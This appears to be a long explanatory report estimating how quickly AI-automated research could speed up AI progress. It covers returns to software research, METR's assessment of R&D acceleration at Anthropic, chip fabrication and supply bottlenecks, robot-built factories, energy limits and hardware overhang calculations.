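The data on compute are poor in both cases. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This would not distort the estimates if the true ratio were different but constant, but it could distort both if the ratio changed. The second estimate has a worse problem, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never varied. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute for experiments and other unreleased work also implies a ratio of nine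 to one, not one to three, though it may define research more broadly.

The paper's mathematics is more reliable than its estimate of the elasticity. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort has an upper limit. Software progress could still explode, but only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, so they think an elasticity below 1 nearly rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

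### Improvements that only work at scale

Fixed chips could also limit software because a better algorithm may only be useful in a bigger training run. GovAI describes a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the run contributed a factor of 2,700, while those that help equally at any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

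Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean. In it, a model's ability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising A from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more compute. Under these assumptions, automated researchers could find much better algorithms that nobody had enough compute to benefit from.

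Researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because they were preparing for large scale. Training runs were growing every year, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that made the most of a fixed amount of compute. A company with a fixed supply of chips would look for such methods, as university groups with few GPUs already do to some extent. The historical record isn't enough to tell whether this explanation is right, because AI research has never gone through a long period without growth in compute.

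### Returns to software research

Even if experiments are no obstacle, an explosion isn't certain, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers. The usual measure is the return to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

If AI does the research, progress speeds up when the return is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Doubling efficiency allows the same chips to run twice as many researchers. With a return of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes just as long as the last. With a return of 2, it takes only 1.4 times as much work, so it takes 71% as long. With a return of 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long.

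In a GovAI paper, Karthik Tadepalli collects estimates of the return in several fields and adds a new one for AI. The last column below shows what each central estimate would mean if the first doubling took a month and software could improve by twelve orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings.

| Field | Return | Range | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
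| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer | 160 years |
| AI, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter | 19 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter | 7.5 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter | 3.6 months |

A modest difference in the return changes the length of the takeoff from a few months to more than a century, and most of the ranges include values above and below 1. These times are only illustrations, because they leave out the time it takes to train each new model and assume that the return stays constant all the way to the limit.

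Adding researchers brings diminishing returns partly because some of their work is redundant. Two teams may have the same idea, or one may spend a month on something that another team's result has already made pointless. Economists represent this by raising research effort to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much progress.

This penalty for parallel work is another reason serial speed matters. If every researcher worked twice as fast, and their computers kept up, the same research would take half the time with no extra duplication. But extra chips mostly add more copies of AI researchers rather than making each one faster, so the estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million of them overstates how much they would speed up its research, even if all of them were excellent.

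### Which kind of progress runs short

In Tadepalli's model, AI can contribute more to research in two ways. It can become more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, so that each chip does more work on the tasks AI can already do. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency grew, the tasks that still needed people would limit progress. Growth in capability alone would spread the same chips over more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

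Tadepalli measured capability with the time horizon, a figure published by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. On that basis, the return for capability is 3.45, far above the dividing line, and the return for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table.

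Tadepalli varied the inputs at random to reflect the uncertainty in the data. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends mainly on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten, and knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

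Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability. It also comes from a model in which all the chips run AI researchers and none are used to test ideas. If research compute is a serious bottleneck, the chance is lower than the model implies. The chance could also be higher, because AI might become better than any person at choosing what to work on, and the model counts that only as a gain in efficiency.

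### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues derive their condition for self-sustaining acceleration from one cycle of the software loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI, the AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

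1. For the link from research effort to algorithms, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so the result is 1.
2. For the link from algorithms to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points, so one point takes about 17% more effective compute.
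3. For the link from capability back to research effort, they have almost no data, so they calculate the value it would need. This is where their 15% threshold comes from: if one more point raises research effort by less than that, the next point takes longer than the last.

One estimate of the actual figure uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. If the fourfold gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%.

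This puts AI below the threshold, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the first elasticity is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is less than 9%. But if labour accounts for only half of research effort, making staff four times as productive doubles the effort, and the 9% becomes about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is probably too high. The 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest gains were probably worth more than earlier ones.

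The growth of research inputs is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the same progress implies a lower return on those inputs.

Passing the test for a while wouldn't guarantee an explosion, since AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses half of their arithmetic capacity, the best possible rewrite can only double its speed. Rapid progress on such a task could produce a spurt that ended when only problems AI was bad at remained.

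A METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe provides some experimental evidence for this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which programmers compete in public. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars per run they found almost nothing more, while people kept finding gains for roughly $2,500 per 1%. The agents seemed to find the easy improvements and then get stuck. The result covers only one task and the agents available by July 2026, and a more capable model might find some of the harder improvements too.

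### How much AI speeds up research now

Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, estimated how much more productive this makes researchers. If they used to spend half their time on code, and the rest of their work is no faster, eight times the code makes them about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as productive. Kwa's central guess is lower, at 2.5, partly because AI writes longer programs than people do and partly because people now ask for code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

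Making researchers more productive speeds up research by a smaller factor. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. If compute is fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up research by a factor of about 1.8, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

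Staff surveys usually give higher numbers, but there are good reasons to distrust them. In a 2025 METR trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down by about 20%, yet they thought it had sped them up by about 20%. METR (2026) also found that one of Anthropic's staff surveys offered little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample and the way the company had asked its questions.

The most detailed study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a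 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The trend has also steepened before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found that progress became two to three times as fast with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Those models also used more computing power for each answer.

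### What a doubling can show while compute is growing

In its study, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is evidence that something other than chips made progress faster. But Anthropic's compute was still growing at something like its usual rate, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if the supply of chips had been fixed.

Stopping the growth in chips would make a large difference. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, and in Greenblatt's formula a tripling of compute multiplies research effort by about 1.6. To compensate for each year without new chips, research labour would have to grow by an extra factor of 2.5. AI might supply that much labour, but the present acceleration comes on top of the growth in chips.

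Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour METR's result would take. Models improve through better software and larger training runs, so if only software sped up, its pace had to more than double for overall progress to double. Software had to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, as in the bottom row of the first table, where the pace is the square root of labour. Those speedups would therefore take between six and nine times the labour. Allowing for wider uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten times, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times.

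The agreement between ten and twelve fits a world with a compute ceiling almost as well as a world without one. With r = −0.4, a software pace of 2.5 to 3 times normal takes between 11 and 22 times the labour, a range that includes twelve. Only the harshest case, r = −1, conflicts with the estimates, because the pace could then never have more than doubled. Even that case is possible if METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, since software that supplied half of the earlier progress would then have needed a pace only 1.8 times normal.

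*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That matters for the near future, but all versions of the formula with a ceiling well above 2 also allow some further acceleration from here. These versions diverge only when labour has grown a hundredfold or more.

Cunningham and colleagues propose more direct tests. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling the researchers would raise the pace of progress by 33% with r = −1, 38% with r = −0.4 and 41% with r = 0, and a survey of managers could not distinguish these figures. With a hundred times as many researchers, the pace would be 2, 4 or 10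 times as fast, respectively, and the difference would be easy to detect. No company could hire that many people, but it could run the experiment with AI researchers, as long as they can do the whole job and the team's compute for experiments does not increase.

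## How quickly could AI improve and multiply the chips themselves?

A company whose research has stalled for lack of computing power needs better chips or more of them. AI could help with both, but slowly at first. A chip that an AI finishes designing today will take most of a year to reach a data centre. A chip factory that starts construction today will probably not reach full output until around 2030. So the first year of a takeoff would run almost entirely on chips that already exist or are in production.

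### From a design to a working data centre

A finished chip design is a set of files describing billions of transistors and the wires between them. Specialists turn these files into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A factory, called a fab, prints the layers one after another on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres wide. A packaging plant joins the chips to stacks of memory, and a data centre supplies them with power and cooling.

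The table gives typical times in late 2026. Those for design, masks, memory and data centres are rough industry norms.

| Stage | Duration | What more thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | 2 to 3 years | Most of it |
| Making the masks | Several weeks | Very little |
| Waiting for a reserved place in a fab | About 6 months | Little while fabs are full |
| Processing wafers and packaging chips | 4 to 6 months | Some of the queuing |
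| Making memory stacks (at the same time) | About 6 months | Some of the queuing |
| Building a data centre with power and cooling | 1 to 2 years, or more if the grid connection is slow | Planning and paperwork |
| Building a fab and bringing it to full output | 3 to 5 years | Planning, and tracing faults once it opens |
| Developing a new manufacturing process and the fabs for it | 5 to 7 years | Choosing better experiments |

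Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives the times for reserving a place and for processing and packaging. SemiWiki quotes C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Wei gives the figure for a new process in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and adds that there are "no shortcuts".

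Some stages overlap, since companies start building data centres long before the chips arrive. Some can also go much faster than usual. In 2024 xAI took about four months to open a data centre in Memphis, using an existing factory building and mobile gas turbines.

Wafers take months because they go through about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. If processing takes four months, that is about 35 minutes per step, including the time between steps. Some of that time goes to chemical processes, such as growing an oxide film, that a smarter engineer running the furnace can't speed up. But wafers also spend a lot of time waiting, because some machines treat 25 at once and others only one. Customers can pay a large premium for a "hot lot", which skips the queue, so a fab can finish a few wafers much sooner than usual, but not all of them.

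The same delay slows research. An engineer who changes an early step may have to finish the wafer to find out whether its transistors still work. Engineers often save time by running only a few steps on a test wafer, but a complete test of a new process takes months, and each process needs many rounds of testing.

### How much growth comes from better chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 1.7 doublings a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which accounts for half a doubling a year. The other 1.2 doublings, about 70% of the growth, come from companies more than doubling their spending each year.

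The number of chips has grown more slowly than the spending. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC expects its shipments of wafers for AI chips to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. Buyers now pay more for the chips from each wafer and for the memory and packaging that go with them.

Spending can't keep growing this fast for long, because ten more years at the same rate would multiply it more than 4,000-fold. Growth may already be slowing. Culpium reports that NVIDIA's revenue rose 65% to $216 billion in its last full financial year, and Epoch AI puts growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6-fold for the year to late 2026. If spending stopped rising, growth in installed computing power would eventually fall to about 1.4-fold a year.

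### What is in short supply in late 2026

For now, the big AI companies can afford more chips than they can get. In late 2025, Wei said TSMC's capacity for advanced wafers was "about three times short" of demand (Semicon Leaders Asia, *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply*, 2025). In October 2026, he said the gap was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).

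TSMC has responded by building or converting nine fab phases (sections of a factory site) a year, up from an average of four. Each fab still takes years to build, but TSMC is building more of them in parallel, much as GPUs sped up computing by doing more calculations at once. The company plans to raise capacity for N2, its newest process, by 70% a year through 2028.

Converting old production lines is faster than building new ones. TSMC's 3-nanometre process uses 85–90% of the same machines as the previous generation. Global Semi Research describes a conversion at an older fab in central Taiwan that should add 25,000 wafers a month within a year. For comparison, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a press report that total 3-nanometre output was heading for 180,000 wafers a month. Moving capacity from phones and cars to AI chips would also help,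 but only once, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue.

More wafers would be of little use without more packaging. TSMC joins processors to memory mainly with a packaging method called CoWoS. Its CoWoS capacity is growing about 80% a year, but packaging was still short in July 2026, according to *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's summary of that month's earnings call. Memory is also scarce. TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) forecast that demand for high-bandwidth memory would grow by more than 70% in 2026, while the three main manufacturers had little room to expand. TrendForce also expected ordinary memory prices to rise by more than 70% as those manufacturers moved production to AI products.

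Accounts of power shortages conflict. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with electricity. Two months later, Wei told investors that wafers were the main bottleneck, because the large cloud companies had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier. By October TSMC had sent its own staff to inspect American data centres and was satisfied with what they found, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors that its customers can use everything it makes. Both men may be right, because one company can run out of power while another is waiting for chips.

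Supplies of wafers, packaging and memory are each growing by roughly 70–80% a year. If an AI found a way to double the output of TSMC's fabs, the shortage of memory would soon limit production, so the AI would have to improve several industries at once to speed up overall chip production by much.

### Transistors in 2026

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. TSMC began mass production on its N2 process at the end of 2025 and plans to start on the successor, A14, in 2028. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area. A14 chips should also use 25–30% less power at the same speed, or run 10–15% faster at the same power. New processes used to double the number of transistors per unit area. At the pace from N2 to A14, doubling would take about ten years.

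Energy efficiency is improving somewhat faster. Cutting power by 25–30% gives 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per joule, so better transistors alone double efficiency every five to seven years. GPU efficiency has been doubling every 2.7 years. If that continues, about half of the improvement will have to come from other sources, such as better circuit designs and numbers with fewer bits.

The cost of a transistor used to fall by 20–30% a year. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains this with a simple formula:

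cost per transistor = cost of processing each unit of area × area per transistor

Each new manufacturing process halved the area of a transistor. The cost of processing a given area rose only slowly, partly because manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers. If the area halves every three years and the processing cost stays the same, a transistor gets 21% cheaper each year. If it halves every two years, the drop is nearly 30%. But the last increase in wafer size was around 2002, and the area stopped halving every two years in 2014. With TSMC's A14 process, a transistor will get cheaper only if the cost of processing a wafer rises by less than about 20%, and TSMC doesn't publish that cost.

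### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling transistor density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The data support the conclusion that chip progress could continue if AI did the research, although people often cite them as evidence that progress is running out.

Density doubled about 20 times over the roughly four decades that the study covers, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. So each doubling of research effort came with nearly five doublings of density, and human research teams had to grow by only about 15% every two years to keep density doubling at that pace. If AI did the research, doubling the performance of chips would double the number of AI researchers they could run, far more than the extra 15% needed.

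Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, put the return to hardware research at 5 on this evidence, compared with about 1 for software and 0.32 for technology in the economy as a whole. In their model, growth becomes explosive if

0.5 × A + Y + S + 5 × H > 1

where each letter is the share of tasks that AI has automated: H in hardware research, S in software research, A in other research and Y in the production of goods and services. AI that did just over a fifth of hardware research would meet the condition even if it did nothing else. A later paper by the same economists, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulates a world in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years.

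A value of 5 is probably too high for the years ahead. Most of the data come from decades when Dennard scaling still worked, and A14's density gain of 20% is a poor return on several years' work by a very large industry. Chip researchers also used increasingly expensive laboratories and machines, so past gains weren't due to thinking alone. Forethought accepts that the return to thinking alone would be lower and would fall further as chips approached physical limits, but still expects it to be above 1.

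### What AI has done for chips so far

The gains companies have published are useful but small. In 2022 NVIDIA reported that an AI system had designed circuits for adding numbers that were up to 25% smaller than those from standard design software, with no loss of speed. Google uses a system called AlphaChip to arrange the parts of its AI chips. For the generation announced in 2024, Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts had wires 6.2% shorter than its engineers' layouts. Outside researchers dispute whether AlphaChip does better than the commercial software that chip designers already use.

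AI has also improved the low-level code that tells chips how to do each calculation. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. It sped up one important routine in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that routine must have taken only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming chip.

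Today's models are far more capable than the ones behind these results, so AI may now be able to do much more.

TSMC uses AI in its fabs to choose machine settings and decide when to clean equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says AI has cut more than 20% from the time needed to check new machines and prepare them for mass production. That shortens one part of opening a fab, but the fab still has to be built first.

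### How long the chip technology loop takes

Even when a fab can start on a new design within weeks, it takes much longer to make enough of the new chips to matter. Forethought estimates from NVIDIA's revenue growth that the world needs about 12 months to make as many AI chips as it already has.

Suppose the world has a million AI chips and makes another million over the next year. If the new chips are no faster than the old ones, total computing power doubles. If AI makes each new chip twice as fast, the total triples. So after a year of production, doubling the speed of new chips gives the world only 50% more computing power than it would have had anyway.

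Forethought still thinks this loop is more likely than not to speed up over time. Setting aside obstacles such as regulation, it gives these rough odds that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the work:

| Loops that AI has automated | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

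The odds are highest for the slowest loop. A loop can be almost certain to accelerate and still take years to get going.

Most models behind such estimates assume that a large enough research workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible because researchers can divide their work into only so many useful parts at any given time. The limit rises as they get better tools, such as simulators that allow many tests at once or systems for coordinating teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, an explosion happens as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly than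 the technology, AI could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't know which case is right, and notes that hardly anyone has studied the question. But chip research looks more exposed to this problem than software research, because many of its experiments take months. Circuit designers already do most of their testing in simulation, so AI could speed them up a lot. Simulation is less reliable for new materials and new kinds of transistors, so engineers have to make samples to test them.

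Even with excellent returns, a minimum time per round matters here, as it did in Solomonoff's thought experiment. Suppose the first doubling of chip performance takes two years, AI does all the research, and the return is 5. Each doubling then takes 15% more work than the last but has twice as many AI researchers, so it takes 57% as long. A 200-fold improvement, about as much as present chip technology allows, would take a little over four and a half years. If each generation of chips takes at least a year to develop, manufacture and install, it would take almost nine years. If every doubling took two years, it would take about 15.

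Forethought replies that AI would shorten the delays, starting with the quickest processes and using those gains to speed up the slower ones. That is plausible for queues, paperwork and badly planned experiments, which cause much of the delay today. AI seems less likely to save much time on the thousands of physical steps in making a wafer unless it first invents a different way to make chips.

### Robots that build factories

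The chip production loop could eventually grow much faster, because robots can build more robots. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion and expects it to start after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. At first, AI would direct human workers, advising each one through a phone or headset and planning the work of whole factories. Forethought guesses this could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, and in the last stage microscopic machines would build things almost atom by atom.

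Forethought makes two estimates of how long the robots would take to double in number. The first is based on American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. This suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, and better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. For the second, Forethought assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. After adding the cost of building new factories quickly and subtracting the wages of human planners, Forethought again gets about a year. But in one part of its appendix, Forethought concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years".

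Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the number of robots grows eightfold in the first three years and then 500-fold in the next two years and eight months. Forethought thinks doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

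These estimates use averages for all of manufacturing, but chip factories are among the hardest things to build. A fab needs printing machines from ASML, which need lenses, lasers and other parts from specialised suppliers. ASML delivered its first "High-NA" machine, the newest type, to Intel at the end of 2023, and TSMC doesn't plan to use the type in production until 2030. Robots that could build cars or more robots might still be unable to reproduce this supply chain. Fruit flies are also a weak precedent because, as Forethought points out, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and hardware that can may take longer to make.

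More workers can't remove every delay either. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

Still, today's construction times aren't a physical minimum. In October 2026, TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with mass production due to start in the first half of 2028, according to 张. That is less than two years after the announcement, although the company may have begun planning earlier and the fab will need more time to reach full output. Wei gave his estimate of two to three years when asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, and he had some reason to discourage a possible competitor. AI and robots working day and night could perhaps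 halve these times, but that would still be too slow for a takeoff lasting a few months.

### The limits set by energy

If factories could keep multiplying, energy would eventually limit how many chips the world could run. Davidson and colleagues calculated how far away this limit was in early 2025:

1. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise about 100-fold.
2. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy then used.
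3. Multiplied together, these allow 300,000 times as much energy for AI, or about five orders of magnitude.
4. Collecting all the energy the sun gives off, with equipment in space, would allow another factor of a billion, or nine more orders of magnitude.

The figure for Earth is an extreme, because three thousand times the energy people use today is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Collecting that much would require covering much of the land and sea with solar panels.

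Neither limit has much effect on the early years of a takeoff. If the energy available to AI doubled every year, it would take about 18 years to reach the limit on Earth and another 30 to use the sun's full output. After two years, AI would be using only four times as much energy as at the start. Even a 100-fold increase, which requires no growth in the world's electricity supply, would take between six and seven years. The limit on Earth would matter within a year or two only if the number of chip factories and solar panels could double every month from the start, and making a single wafer currently takes more than a month.

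## What is a hardware overhang, and do hardware limits shrink it?

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that people could use for more powerful AI as soon as they had the software. A takeoff lasting only months would have to run mainly on chips that already exist. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" in at least three ways, and a limit on hardware can shrink the overhang in one sense while enlarging it in another.

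### Copies, scale-ups and pauses

In its oldest sense, a hardware overhang concerns the hardware needed to run AI. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone finishes the software. Many such systems would probably exist soon after the first. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) called this a "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI* and thought that AIs could quickly outnumber people.

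Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk with Carl Shulman on how the speed of a takeoff depends on whether hardware or software is the main obstacle. If it is hardware, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so an intelligence explosion can at first go no faster than the supply of hardware. If it is software, computers will keep getting cheaper for years after they are powerful enough to run human-level AI. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is ready. The price of running one copy when the hardware was first ready will then pay for about 1,000. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be gradual and a late one sudden, and that it was hard to argue for one that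 was both late and smooth.

In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant doubted that developers would leave so much cheap hardware unused, because if hardware helps and can partly replace good software, they should have bought a lot of it long before AI reached human level. Another participant answered that the right algorithm might not work at all until it was complete, but admitted that the sudden jump in software would then need explaining. Events have mostly supported the first participant, since AI companies have bought as many chips as they could at every stage.

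AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word in a newer sense, to mean how far leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and the law allowed it, especially by training with more computation. For example, a company whose largest training run uses 1% of the computing power it could get within a few months has a hundredfold overhang.

People also use the term in debates about pausing AI development. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, imagines a worldwide five-year ban on making AI more capable. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, companies can immediately train much larger models, and AI improves extremely fast for a while.

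### How many copies could a training cluster run?

Shulman and Sandberg's picture of an early, gradual takeoff assumed that the first human-level AI would occupy its makers' whole computer. Language models don't work that way, because training one takes far more computation than running a copy. Once training is over, the same chips can run a great many copies:

1. Training a model with N weights on D tokens of data takes about 6 × N × D operations.
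2. If training lasts T seconds, the cluster does 6 × N × D / T operations per second.
3. Generating one token takes about 2 × N operations.
4. Dividing the cluster's rate by the cost of a token gives 3 × D / T tokens per second.

The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model needs proportionally more chips for both training and running. A cluster that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 10 million seconds (just under four months) can generate 9 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 180,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, which is about the standard speed of GPT-6 Astra.

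Each of these copies works without breaks and writes 4.3 million tokens a day. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, so each copy does the work of nearly nine researchers, and together the copies do the work of about 1.6 million. The estimate of 20 million researchers for OpenAI is larger because it covers all of the company's chips, not just one training cluster.

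Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, made the same kind of estimate in years of human thought. Training GPT-3 took as much computation as generating 900 billion tokens. That is about 3,400 years of thinking at 380 words a minute, Steinhardt's figure for the speed of human thought. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion would leave its makers with enough computing power to do a hundred times as much thinking, or 340,000 years' worth, in the time the training took. Steinhardt forecast 1.8 million years for 2030, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

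The calculation assumes that the company stops training and uses the whole cluster to run copies, and that the chips are as efficient at generating text as they were at training. Reinforcement learning would raise the number of copies. If it doubled the total computation in the same four months, the company would need twice as many chips, which could then run twice as many copies.

### What memory and speed do to the count

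*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a LessWrong post by devrandom, starts from measured speeds. One H100 generates about 2,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, and Meta trained that model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. The formula gives nearly the same speed, 1,950 tokens a second per GPU, from the 15 trillion training tokens and 6.4 million GPU-hours that Meta reported for this model. The total is higher than 180,000 because the cluster was large for such a small model and could have trained it in 11 days.

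Commenters objected that the chips would run out of memory first. All the copies on a machine can share one set of weights, but each copy must also store intermediate results for every token it has read or written. For Llama 3 70B, these take up about a third of a megabyte per token, or 33 gigabytes for a 100,000-token task, which later versions of the model can handle. On a machine with eight H100s, the weights fill 140 of the 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for 15 copies. The whole cluster could then run about 45,000 copies on long tasks instead of 1.2 million. Memory bandwidth gives nearly the same limit. The machine takes 24 milliseconds to read 640 gigabytes, so each of the 15 copies can write only about 40 tokens a second.

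The problem could be worse for larger models. One commenter considered a model with 100 trillion weights, roughly as many as the brain has synapses, and assumed each copy needs working memory equal to only 1% of the memory that holds the weights. A million copies would need about 10 million GPUs. Another commenter replied that the prices AI companies charge suggest a milder penalty, because generating a token costs perhaps three to ten times as much as reading one. That penalty would reduce the 180,000 copies to between 18,000 and 60,000. Newer models also store less data per token than Llama 3.

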